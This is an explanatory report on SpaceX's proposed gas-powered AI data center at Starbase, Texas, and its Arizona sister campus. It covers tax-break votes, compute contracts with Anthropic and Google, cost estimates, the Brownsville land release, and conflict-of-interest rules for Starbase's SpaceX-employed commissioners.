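# SpaceX's $24 billion gas-powered AI data center at Starbase, Texas

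## What SpaceX has proposed

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans to build a gas-fired power plant and an artificial-intelligence data center in Starbase, the small Texas city around its launch site near the Mexican border. The company expects to spend about $24 billion on the first phases. On November 6, 2026, the city posted notice of a December 9 hearing on a tax break for the project. The plan drew national attention after Bloomberg and Reuters first reported on the notice on November 9.

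Under the plan in the notice, SpaceX would "construct, own, and operate a gas-fired power plant and super-compute facility" on about 444 acres inside the city limits (Hiar and Webb, 2026, *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown*). "Super-compute facility" is the city's name for the data center. The $24 billion covers only the initial stages, according to the same document (Greenwood, 2026, *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*). SpaceX may expand the site later, so the finished project could cost a good deal more. *SpaceX planea construir centro de datos y una planta de gas* (2026), La República's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, described the plan as the latest sign that Musk wants SpaceX to control its own natural gas supply chain.

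On November 12, SpaceX announced plans to invest more than $74 billion in two campuses, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses* (2026). More than $24 billion would go to Starbase and roughly $50 billion to a site in Cochise County, in southeastern Arizona. The Arizona campus, which Musk has named Colossus 3, is near Willcox, about 80 miles east of Tucson.

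The Starbase project would be off-grid, with its own generators supplying all its power. The Willcox campus in Arizona would buy power from the grid through two electric cooperatives, which are utilities owned by their customers. SpaceX told Reuters that the Willcox project could cut cooperative members' bills by up to 20%.

SpaceX forecast about 5,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones in Arizona. In Texas, it expects more than 500 permanent jobs and said the project had already created more than 3,000 construction jobs. The company's figures work out to roughly $50 million of investment per permanent job at either site, which is unsurprising for a data center, where most of the money goes into equipment that a small staff can run.

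### Data centers and electricity

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computer chips that work together on the same calculations. Developers first use the chips to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve, and then to run the finished model for customers. SpaceX says it will train frontier models (the most capable models of the day) at Starbase, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX Plans More Than $74 Billion in Texas, Arizona Data-Center Investments* (2026). These chips use far more electricity than ordinary office servers, and owners run them day and night because they are so expensive. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it also needs power.

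Power is the rate at which a machine makes or uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is the total amount it makes or uses over time, measured in megawatt-hours. A 10 MW generator running at full output for three hours makes 30 megawatt-hours. In both projects, the campus's peak power demand determines how many generators or power lines it needs, while its yearly energy use determines how much fuel is burned. The Willcox campus would draw 6 GW at full size. That is nearly two-thirds of the highest demand ever recorded by Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026).

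Electricity has become a limit on data centers because new power plants and transmission lines take longer to get than chips and buildings. ERCOT, which runs Texas's main grid, used to consider large new customers one at a time but now studies proposed data centers in groups. The deadline to qualify for the first group, Batch Zero, passed in July 2026. ERCOT plans to tell Batch Zero's members in spring how much power each will get, and Hiar and Webb report that the group will receive all the grid's spare capacity between now and 2032. Projects outside the group will probably wait years longer.

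Hiar and Webb therefore expect that the Starbase data center would have to generate its own power for years before it could connect to the grid. SpaceX presents this as a benefit to other Texans, saying the facility is designed to "stand on its own" and leave the public grid alone. The arrangement may well spare the grid, but a company that wanted a large data center in Texas soon and had no place in Batch Zero would have had little choice.

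### How SpaceX came to own an AI company

Musk founded xAI, best known for its chatbot Grok, in 2023 as a separate company to compete with OpenAI and other developers of large AI models. It built a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, powered partly by temporary gas turbines, engines that burn gas to spin a generator. SpaceX, which Musk also led, acquired xAI in February 2026, taking on its models, data centers, and need for electricity. The business is now called SpaceXAI. InternetUA's *SpaceX планує збудувати газову електростанцію та дата-центр у Техасі за $24 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters, attributes SpaceX's need for more computing capacity to the acquisition.

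SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. By the third quarter, the purchase had made AI its largest business, with more than half of its revenue, ahead of rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Google and Anthropic, which compete with it in AI.

### Starbase

Starbase, which incorporated as a city in 2025, is near Boca Chica Beach at the southern tip of Texas, around 20 miles east of Brownsville. SpaceX has its headquarters there, along with the launch site for Starship, its largest rocket. A three-member commission governs the city and will vote on SpaceX's tax break. Two of its members work for SpaceX. Mayor Bobby Peden is the company's vice president for testing and launch in Texas, and Commissioner Jordan Buss is its senior director for environment, health and safety. The third member,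 Lois Wallace, conducts clinical trials for a pharmaceutical company.

The company had a large presence in the area long before the city existed. Cameron County, which contains both Starbase and Brownsville, signed its first tax abatement with SpaceX in 2014, an agreement to give up some or all of the property tax on a project for a set period. Greenwood reports that by 2024 the county, using SpaceX's own numbers, put the company's investment at more than $3 billion and its workforce there, including contractors, at more than 3,400. The first phases of the data center and power plant would cost about eight times what SpaceX had spent on infrastructure at Starbase by then.

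The new site is near the Port of Brownsville, some distance from the launch pad, and belonged to the city of Brownsville until this year. In August, Brownsville's commissioners voted unanimously on a first reading to release the land, according to a meeting summary from Govly (2026). Starbase later annexed it, so the 90-day moratorium on data centers that Brownsville began in early November does not apply to the project.

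### Who decides what

No single authority approves or rejects either project as a whole, and some of the coverage has been unclear about this. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* is misleading both in describing a "massive 10 gigawatt site" and in saying that it "goes up for approval in December".

On December 9, the Starbase City Commission is due to consider a property tax abatement under Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code and an economic development agreement under Chapter 380 of the state's Local Government Code, which lets Texas cities offer grants and loans to businesses. *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026) accurately describes the hearing as being about a possible tax abatement agreement. Neither agreement is a permit to build. If the commissioners rejected both, SpaceX would lose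 the savings it hopes for but would still own the land. The company's claim of 3,000 construction jobs so far suggests that it has not been waiting for the vote.

As for the 10 gigawatts, the number probably comes from a target for the whole company. Musk told investors in October that SpaceX planned to build at least 10 GW of AI computing capacity in 2027, at all its sites together. The figures on record for Starbase are lower: 750 MW of gas turbines, plus about 4.3 GW of fuel cells if EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026) is right. (A fuel cell turns gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without a flame.)

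Cameron County decides separately on its own property tax. On November 17, its commissioners voted 3-2 against opening talks with SpaceX on a 10-year, 100% abatement. According to *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026), Joey Lopez, one of the two commissioners who voted for talks, said afterwards that there would be no second meeting and that the request was dead. *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* (Giella, 2026) gives the same terms for the Starbase abatement, but Greenwood found neither a value nor a duration in the city's notice.

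The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues the state permits that limit the power plant's air pollution. On November 16, it granted a permit for 35 gas turbines that allows up to 248 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form ozone. The commissioners in Starbase and Cameron County handle the tax break separately and have no say over the state's air permits.

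In Arizona, the Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission will vote on December 9 on whether to grant SpaceX the special use authorization it needs to build a data center on the proposed site. The commission's decision is final unless someone appeals to the county's elected Board of Supervisors, according to *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (De Leon, 2026). The planning staff's recommendation does not bind the commission.

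A company called Tombstone Resources filed the application on October 30 without mentioning SpaceX. In a letter of November 24, SpaceX confirmed that it wholly owns Tombstone Resources and will build, own and operate the campus. It also argued that the county vote decides whether, where and on what conditions the campus can be built, and that other agencies will rule on other matters later (De Leon, 2026, *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing*).

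The company wrote that letter to answer Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, who had asked the county on November 19 to postpone the vote until state and federal agencies had reviewed the project. On December 1, the supervisors voted 3-0 to reply that her request deserved no more weight than a letter from any private citizen living outside the county (De Leon, 2026, *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*). Davis (2026), in *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX's $50B AI data center near Willcox*, reports heavy public opposition, and a petition against the permit had 2,400 signatures by mid-November.

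The size of the Arizona site may still change. SpaceX's proposal covered 747 acres, but Focal News' *SpaceX Expands Cochise County Data Center Request to 1,300 Acres* (2026) reported on December 5 that the company had asked to add about 600 more. As of that date, neither vote had been held.

### Timeline

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 or 21 | Brownsville's commission gives its first approval to releasing the 444-acre site, which Starbase later annexes | Govly; Occhino |
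| September | SpaceX applies to TCEQ for an air permit for 35 gas turbines | Hiar and Webb |
| October 30 | Tombstone Resources, a SpaceX subsidiary, applies to Cochise County for the Willcox campus | De Leon |
| November 6 | Starbase posts the hearing notice | Hiar and Webb |
| November 9 | Bloomberg and Reuters report the Starbase plan | La República; InternetUA |
| November 12 | SpaceX announces more than $74 billion for the two campuses | Reuters |
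| November 16 | TCEQ issues the air permit for the turbines | Occhino |
| November 17 | Cameron County votes 3-2 against talks on a tax break | Occhino |
| November 19 | Arizona's attorney general asks Cochise County to delay its vote | Giella |
| December 1 | Cochise County's supervisors vote 3-0 to rebuff the attorney general | De Leon |
| December 9 | Starbase considers the tax abatement and development agreement; Cochise County's planning commission votes on the special use authorization | Greenwood; De Leon |

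## Why SpaceX wants the computing capacity, and what $24 billion buys

SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting computers to companies whose models compete with Grok. In the third quarter of 2026, its total revenue was $14.6 billion, 161% more than a year earlier, as Gerut reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Its AI segment, now named Super Intelligence, brought in $7.56 billion, or 52% of the total. A year earlier, the segment's revenue was $813 million, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX's capital spending for the 2026 quarter was $19.6 billion, of which $16.44 billion, more than twice the segment's revenue, went to AI.

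### The tenants

The growth began in May 2026 with a contract between SpaceX and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In return, it got access to about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, at SpaceX's Memphis-area data centers, Colossus and Colossus II.

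Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX has kept growing. In September, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's share-offering documents that put the deal's ceiling at $84.5 billion, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (凤凰网, 2026). The public version of October 26 raised the ceiling to $120.5 billion. Anthropic will now pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings.

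Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month a few weeks after Anthropic signed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (2026). That is roughly $8,400 per GPU per month, compared with $3,800 under Anthropic's original terms, though the two companies may well be renting different chips. The start-up Reflection AI also rents capacity, according to 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. In July SpaceX was also discussing a Pentagon contract that could be worth billions of dollars.

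Anthropic is by far the largest of these customers. SpaceX's quarterly filing attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic on October 29 (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, 2026). That is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. Only one other customer accounted for more than a tenth of SpaceX's revenue, and 杨 thinks it was probably several US government agencies counted together (*SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*, 2026). If so, Google accounted for at most a tenth and was not yet paying its full rate, which would have come to 19% of the quarter's revenue.

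SpaceX's two big tenants, Anthropic and Google, can both leave in 2027. Either side can cancel Anthropic's two agreements on 90 days' notice, one after January and the other after March, so Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026), although Musk says Google wants more capacity.

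Musk wrote in May that the short term of the Anthropic contracts "was our request". A quick exit lets SpaceX take its GPUs back if it needs them for Grok. The 90-day clause also helped SpaceX respond when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked why it had not filed the contracts with its prospectus. A company must file a contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that the clause was inconsistent with such dependence, and that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier AI computing was so scarce.

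The second part of that answer is weaker than it looks. Anthropic would be most likely to leave if it could get cheaper computing elsewhere, but then SpaceX's other potential customers could too, so the clause would protect SpaceX least when it most needed protection. Anthropic's share of revenue has also risen since SpaceX gave that answer, from 19.5% in the second quarter to 34.5% in the third.

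If Anthropic left SpaceX in early 2027, it would be short of computers. It plans to set up its own data centers, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and it has contracts with smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda, but most of that capacity is not ready. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic's right to leave begins before the long-term capacity meant to replace SpaceX's arrives. The danger to SpaceX therefore probably grows later, as its tenants' other suppliers finish building. By then SpaceX would have spent much of the money on Starbase and Willcox.

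Analysts disagree about how long the business can last. Sean Cray of Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium because customers need computing immediately and large data centers take years to build. Sridhar Tayur, who teaches operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the rentals were "a one-off thing". According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett worries that the buildout needs customers from outside the technology sector. SpaceX does not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such customers.

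### What the Starbase computers are for

SpaceX said in a permit application that the facility would train an AI model for Starmind, its planned network of data center satellites, according to EconoTimes. The company has not said how much of the facility's capacity the model would need.

Musk wants to put data centers in space partly to get around the shortage of electricity on the ground, since satellites can run on sunlight. Gas is the quicker option for now, according to *As AI power demand soars, Musk turns to natural gas*, Business Report's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Quiroz-Gutierrez expects orbital data centers to be years away. If Starmind is delayed, SpaceX would need another use for its large data center in Texas.

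SpaceX could easily switch, at least technically, because the same GPUs can train its own model one month and run a competitor's the next. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting other capacity there to Anthropic. The permit application is therefore good evidence of what SpaceX now intends for Starbase, but weaker evidence of who will be using the computers in 2029.

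### The targets for 2027

Starbase is one part of a much larger expansion. SpaceX announced its 10 GW target for 2027 on its first earnings call, in August. *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an article from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers and chips, reports that SpaceX had raised the figure to about 13 GW by early November (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). The Wall Street Journal estimates, according to Business Report, that SpaceX has roughly 2 GW now and could have around 10 GW, or possibly 15, by the end of 2027.

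SemiAnalysis estimates that the 13 GW SpaceX would add in a year and a half is about as much as all the data center capacity Google built between 1999 and 2026. Many readers told the firm that even the original 10 GW was impossible.

SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX can do it. It counts 3.6 GW already under construction at several sites and says it has identified more than 9 GW in total. Its analysts track construction through satellite images and local filings. In September they reported more than 2 GW of new sites at Colossus II and Starbase, before any data halls there had risen above ground. They have a decent record with Musk's projects. In September 2025 they named Colossus II as the first gigawatt data center, when many in the industry still regarded on-site gas power as an experiment.

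The argument depends mostly on how fast SpaceX can build. In the Memphis area, SpaceX finished a building nicknamed MiniHard in about five months, and SemiAnalysis expects the next one, just over the state line in Mississippi, to take about four. At that pace, SpaceX could start a building as late as July or August 2027 and still count it toward that year's total. SemiAnalysis is therefore not very concerned that only 3.6 GW, a little over a quarter of the target, was under construction in early November.

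The capacity SemiAnalysis has found is still up to 4 GW short of the 13 GW target. The firm also sells its data center forecasts to subscribers, and the article partly advertises them. Its count of construction is more useful than its confidence about the rest, because the 3.6 GW of work is visible from above and the 13 GW is still the company's own projection.

xAI brought its first Colossus cluster online in 122 days in 2024, which is the best-known figure for Musk's building speed but a poor guide to Starbase. xAI started with an existing factory, and the 122 days cover only the first cluster of a complex it has been enlarging ever since. For electricity it used truck-mounted turbines, which, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, got around both the grid and permitting. At Starbase, SpaceX is starting on open land and has to build a permanent power plant along with the data center. The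 buildings near Memphis that took four and five months are a fairer comparison, though they were added to a complex that was already running.

### Chips and turbines

SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists possible shortages of power and of critical components, including GPUs, among the risks to its AI business. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, but both of these deserve attention.

When Anthropic announced its first deal with SpaceX, it described Colossus as having more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At that ratio, 10 GW would power around 7 million GPUs. Newer chips use more power each, so the real number would be lower, but still several million. Musk's goal for the end of 2026 is just over 1 million at Colossus II. SpaceX would have to buy several times as many the following year, in competition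 with Google, Microsoft and other buyers. The company is also building a $16.8 billion chip factory in Texas, but chip factories take years to reach full production, so it is unlikely to help much in 2027.

Musk has said that electricity, rather than chips, is the main limit on expanding AI computing, according to EconoTimes. The SemiAnalysis figures are consistent with this. The firm finds more than 9 GW of data center capacity on the way but only a little over 8 GW of power under SpaceX's control, and says that SpaceX often settles on a power supply after construction has begun. This is risky because a finished data center without electricity earns nothing while its chips go out of date.

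Turbines are the quickest remedy, but other companies want them too. Microsoft and Meta are both pursuing gas power at their own sites. Musk has bought a manufacturer of gas and diesel turbines, which should give SpaceX some control over its supply. The purchase also suggests he did not expect to get enough turbines by waiting behind other buyers. SpaceX also plans to rely on fuel cells at Starbase, so its schedule there depends on a second kind of equipment.

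### What a gigawatt costs

SpaceX has not made clear whether the $24 billion includes the chips, and that determines whether the sum is enough for a project of this size.

In September 2026 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which also published 龙's article, reported that Anthropic was in talks to lease up to 1 GW of data center capacity, which would involve an investment of at least $40 billion. That implies a price of at least $40 billion per gigawatt, though the figure is rough because the deal was still under negotiation.

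In a draft of its prospectus, SpaceX put the cost of its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt, but it later deleted the figure. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts this at roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark and concludes that Anthropic's rent would repay the investment in under a month.

That conclusion is almost certainly wrong, because the $2.7 million cannot include the chips. Anthropic's original 325,000 GPUs would need about 440 MW at the Colossus ratio. At $2.7 million per megawatt, that capacity would cost $1.2 billion, or about $3,700 per GPU, but Nvidia's data center GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. The figure makes sense only as the cost of the buildings and their power and cooling equipment.

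The industry benchmark for the same things is then about four times as high, at roughly $11 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting it from $40 billion leaves around $29 billion, or nearly three-quarters of the total, for chips and the hardware that connects them. Neither estimate includes a separate price for a power station. The table shows how much capacity SpaceX's two announced sums would buy at each price.

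| What the price covers | Cost per GW | $24 billion (Starbase) | $50 billion (Willcox) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data center with chips | $40 billion | 0.6 GW | 1.25 GW | Wallstreetcn |
| Buildings, electrical equipment and cooling, at the industry benchmark | $11 billion | 2.2 GW | 4.5 GW | Calculated from Morningstar |
| The same, at SpaceX's draft figure | $2.7 billion | 8.9 GW | 18.5 GW | Morningstar |

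The last row is hard to believe because it would give each campus far more capacity than SpaceX has proposed. Either the company expects to pay more than it did at Colossus II, or the sums include a lot besides buildings.

If the $24 billion includes chips, it would pay for at most about 0.6 GW of computing capacity at Starbase, and somewhat less after the cost of the power plant. That is close to what 750 MW of turbines could support with a few units in reserve. In that case, the first phases would be roughly the part of the campus that runs on turbines, and most of the 4.3 GW of fuel cells would belong to later phases that SpaceX has not publicly priced. Filling a 5 GW campus with computers would cost on the order of $200 billion.

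The difference is just as large in Arizona. If the $50 billion includes chips, it would buy 1.25 GW, about a fifth of the planned 6 GW, and the complete campus would cost about $240 billion. If it is for buildings and their equipment alone, it would cover about three-quarters of the campus, and SpaceX or its tenants would have to pay for the chips separately.

At 2026 prices, $50 billion almost certainly would not pay for 6 GW, though a county that hears the two figures together could reasonably assume it would. Local officials weighing the benefits of the full campus should ask how much of it SpaceX has committed to build.

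### Paying for it

SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to cover the announced spending at Starbase twice over but not the cost of both campuses. In late October, Wallstreetcn, 杨's outlet, also reported that Musk said the company had completed $40 billion in debt financing for GPUs.

Going from 2 GW to Musk's 2027 target of 10 GW would cost $320 billion at $40 billion per gigawatt. But Melissa Otto, who heads research at the forecasting service Visible Alpha, told Gerut that analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to be about $70 billion in 2026 and to reach $197.4 billion only in 2028. The analysts and Musk cannot both be right unless SpaceX builds much more cheaply than others do or someone else buys many of the chips. Otto also expects the company's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, so the analysts already assume heavy borrowing.

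Musk said this fall that debt markets had almost closed to companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and predicted that most of the 200 or more firms that specialize in renting out AI computing would fail or merge. He argued that SpaceX is different because it also has Starlink and its rockets. Starlink and the company's other connectivity services did have an operating profit of $2.37 billion in the third quarter, but that is about a seventh of what SpaceX spent on AI equipment and buildings in the same three months.

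The rest has to come from borrowing, selling shares or rent. According to 凤凰网, SpaceX forecasts AI infrastructure revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion a year once 10 GW is running, or $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's original contract worked out to about $34 billion a year per gigawatt, again using the Colossus ratio of power to chips. The forecast therefore depends on tenants continuing to pay at least close to 2026 prices, which were set during a severe shortage, after SpaceX alone has added several times its present capacity to the market.

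## How the site passed from Brownsville to Starbase

### A city of SpaceX employees

In December 2024, several SpaceX employees asked Cameron County to hold an election on turning the settlement around their launch site into a city. County Judge Eddie Treviño, the county's top elected official, ordered the election on February 12, 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Only registered voters living inside the proposed boundaries could take part. On May 3 they approved the new city by 212 votes to 6, according to unofficial results in The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX workers in South Texas vote yes to create City of Starbase* (2025). The margin is unsurprising because the voters were largely SpaceX employees. IBTimes UK reported that Starbase had almost 500 residents at about that time, many of them in Airstream trailers and modular homes.

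Starbase is a Type C city under Texas law, a form open to communities of 201 to 4,999 people, and is governed by a mayor and two commissioners. It has only the powers that state statutes grant it, while a larger home-rule city like Brownsville can do anything state law does not forbid. Starbase can still zone land, approve buildings, maintain its own streets, tax property and annex more land. It does not control State Highway 4, the only road into town, which the state plans to widen for $192.4 million.

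### The August deal

In July 2026, an unidentified company asked Brownsville for permission to turn a building near the port into a data center. Residents objected loudly and the company withdrew its application, as KRGV's *Data center application withdrawn as Brownsville works on new policy* reported. The applicant may have been unconnected to SpaceX, but Brownsville's commissioners were already working on data center rules when SpaceX came to them a few weeks later about a different piece of land.

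SpaceX wanted Brownsville to release 444.45 acres near the port from both its city limits and its extraterritorial jurisdiction, the area just outside a Texas city's limits where the city has some control over development. SpaceX needed both releases because a Texas city can generally annex only land in its own extraterritorial jurisdiction, so Starbase could not have annexed the tract while it remained in Brownsville's limits or jurisdiction.

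The release changed which government had authority over the land, but Brownsville had never owned it. *Brownsville commissioners approve 444 acre disannexation and SpaceX water agreement* (KRGV, 2026) lists the owners as 48 families or trust members, while *Brownsville Commission Agrees To De-Annex Land Acquired By SpaceX* (jsalinas, KURV radio) says SpaceX had recently acquired the land. Both accounts could be right if SpaceX had agreed to buy it but had not yet completed the purchases.

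Mayor John Cowen said on August 29 that the proposal had reached the city about a week and a half earlier, so the commission's first vote, on August 20 or 21, came within a few days of its arrival. At that meeting, SpaceX discussed paying for water projects, but no amount was settled, according to Govly's *City Commission Special Meeting 08/21/26* (2026).

By the second meeting, the terms had SpaceX paying Brownsville up to $220 million. SpaceX would put $40 million into escrow, an account that holds money until the recipient meets agreed conditions, and follow it with six quarterly payments of $30 million, according to the city's announcement, *COB Approves Water Infrastructure MOU To Support Long-Term Community Growth, 444-Acre Disannexation* (Water Online). The total is a maximum because Brownsville gets the money only as the projects reach their milestones.

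The first $40 million is for a plant that would turn wastewater into 8 million gallons of drinking water a day. KRGV reported an estimated completion date of 2030. The other $180 million would help expand the Southmost Regional Water Authority's desalination plant, adding 10 million gallons a day. Brownsville uses about 21 million gallons a day, so the two projects would nearly double its supply. KRGV put their costs at $40 million and $202 million. SpaceX's money would leave the city $22 million short, or about $9 million short if it can still use the $12.7 million in state grants it had secured for the first project.

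In return for its contribution, SpaceX got the land release but no water. Sheila McCorkle, the company's vice president for Starship legal and regulatory issues, said it would not accept the water agreement unless the commission approved the release with it. She told the commissioners that SpaceX's local operations used about 2 million gallons of water a day and that the company would stay "in line like everyone else", The Texas Tribune reported.

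The final meeting, on Saturday, August 29, lasted six hours, and thirty members of the public spoke. The commissioners asked for 72 hours to think, but McCorkle refused and said the offer would lapse that day, according to the San Antonio Current. The commissioners received the annexation plan about 90 minutes after public comment closed. Some residents kept speaking after the comment period, and police escorted several out of the building. The commission then unanimously approved the release and the water agreement.

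### What Brownsville knew

The commissioners did not know what SpaceX planned to build. McCorkle said the company wanted access to the shipping channel, and that Starbase could bring utilities to the tract faster and more cheaply than Brownsville, which provided none there. She ruled out rocket launches and engine tests. Two days later, Cowen told the Tribune he believed SpaceX would move Starship rockets across the land and ship them to Louisiana by barge.

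There were signs of another purpose. After the meeting, activists found SpaceX job advertisements for a data center mechanical engineer at Starbase, a lawyer for a data center in Brownsville, and a power plant engineer with experience of gas turbines and of supplying data centers. None of the advertisements tied the work to the 444 acres, but SpaceX applied for the air permit for its 35 turbines in September, within about a month of the vote. Such an application takes considerable engineering work, so SpaceX almost certainly had a power plant in mind when McCorkle answered questions on August 29.

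Brownsville has since said that it based its decision on the "information and circumstances presented at the time", Occhino reported. That is probably accurate, but residents had asked at the meeting what SpaceX would do with the land and why it had to be outside the city. The commissioners could have made their votes conditional on an answer, though that would have risked losing the water money.

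In KRGV's *'I did not feel comfortable'* (2026), Cowen argued that the tract would have left the city even after a no vote, and that Brownsville would then not have received the $220 million. He had told the meeting that SpaceX could get the land released through the courts, and activists who attended said McCorkle had also raised that possibility. But according to Fox 26 Houston's *SpaceX pledges up to $220M for Brownsville water projects after land de-annexation*, McCorkle also said that SpaceX would look at property near its other facilities if Brownsville refused. In that case the city would have kept the tract and its authority over it. No court ruled on the matter, so Cowen's argument depends on a lawsuit that SpaceX might not have brought or won.

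Cowen also pointed out that the vacant land brought Brownsville only $200 to $250 a year in property tax, but the city's larger loss was the right to tax whatever SpaceX later put there. A city tax of half a percent on $24 billion would raise $120 million a year, so SpaceX's entire contribution to the water projects would equal less than two years of that revenue. The real revenue would probably have been lower, since computer equipment loses value quickly and Brownsville might have had to offer a tax break of its own. Even so, the commissioners would have bargained very differently if they had known about a $24 billion project.

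### Annexation and the moratorium

Starbase was already planning to grow before Brownsville released the tract. In mid-August, Starbase was considering annexing around 7,100 acres of state and private land (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*, 2026). It completed the annexation on September 21, adding 7,133 acres and growing from roughly 1,000 acres to about 8,100 (Mosbrucker-Garza, *SpaceX’s futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation*, 2026). Texas limits communities of fewer than 2,000 people to two square miles, or 1,280 acres, but only when they incorporate.

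The date Starbase annexed the 444 acres is less clear. The larger plan was about the same size before and after Brownsville's vote, so Starbase either had counted on getting the tract from the beginning or annexed it separately. The annexation was complete by November 6, when Starbase's hearing notice described the site as inside the city limits.

Brownsville held the last public hearing on its data center moratorium in early October. City leaders wanted 90 days to write new regulations, according to KRGV's *Brownsville advances moratorium on data centers* (2026). The moratorium should therefore end in early February 2027.

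If the land had still been in Brownsville, the moratorium would have delayed SpaceX by only about three months, but the permanent rules could have been a much greater obstacle. The city's proposals included a limit of five acres for each data center, and the Starbase site is nearly 90 times that size. They also included a distance of at least a mile from homes, schools, hospitals, places of worship and other data centers.

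Garcia reported in November that the project sidestepped the moratorium. That is a fair description of the result, but the evidence that SpaceX planned it is circumstantial. Brownsville had scheduled a workshop on the moratorium for Tuesday, September 1, three days after the Saturday meeting. Cowen had asked SpaceX to move the vote on the land to that Tuesday, and the company refused. McCorkle explained that SpaceX likes to do things as quickly as possible, which is true of most of its work. Still, a company planning a large data center had an obvious reason to leave a city that was about to restrict such projects.

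### Two SpaceX employees on a commission of three

The move gave SpaceX employees control over decisions about the site. Greenwood reports that Mayor Bobby Peden joined the company in 2013 and moved to Starbase in December 2023. Commissioner Jordan Buss joined SpaceX in 2023 and won a seat in the city's first election. Lois Wallace, the only member from outside the company, has lived in Starbase since 2022. Jenna Petrzelka, a former SpaceX engineering manager, held Wallace's seat first, so every member of the original commission was a current or former SpaceX employee.

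Chapter 171 of the Texas Local Government Code covers conflicts of interest among local officials. It applies when an official has a "substantial interest" in a business, which can mean any of the following:

- owning at least 10% of its voting stock
- owning at least 10%, or $15,000 worth, of the business
- receiving more than 10% of the previous year's gross income from it

Peden and Buss almost certainly meet the income test through their salaries alone. An official with such an interest must file an affidavit describing it before any vote or decision involving the business. The official must also stay out of the matter if the decision would have a special economic effect on the business, distinguishable from its effect on the public. A tax abatement for SpaceX alone would clearly have such an effect. Knowingly breaking these rules is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail.

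If the law had no further provision, the December 9 vote could lack a quorum. The commission has three members and needs two for a quorum, and without Peden and Buss only Wallace could act. Even if Peden and Buss counted toward the quorum by staying in the room, Wallace alone would decide on a tax break for a $24 billion project.

But chapter 171 has an exception. If a majority of the body is required to file affidavits about similar interests in the same decision, and does file them, those officials may take part. Peden and Buss are two of three members, so they can disclose their jobs at SpaceX and then vote on its tax break.

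The exception is sensible because small towns often have few employers and their governments still have to function. In Starbase, though, it has the odd result that the law is less strict with a company that employs most of the commission than with one that employs a single commissioner. If Buss worked elsewhere, Peden would have to abstain and the other two could decide without him. Because SpaceX employs both Peden and Buss, both may vote.

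If either commissioner voted without filing the paperwork, the exception would no longer protect the other, because a majority of the commission would not have filed. A court can void a decision that passed only because of an unlawful vote, and one vote could easily decide the outcome on a three-member commission. Another Texas statute bars tax abatements for property that a member of the city's governing body owns or leases. It is unlikely to help opponents, because SpaceX would own the property, and an employee who holds shares in a company does not own its land.

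### Is Starbase a company town?

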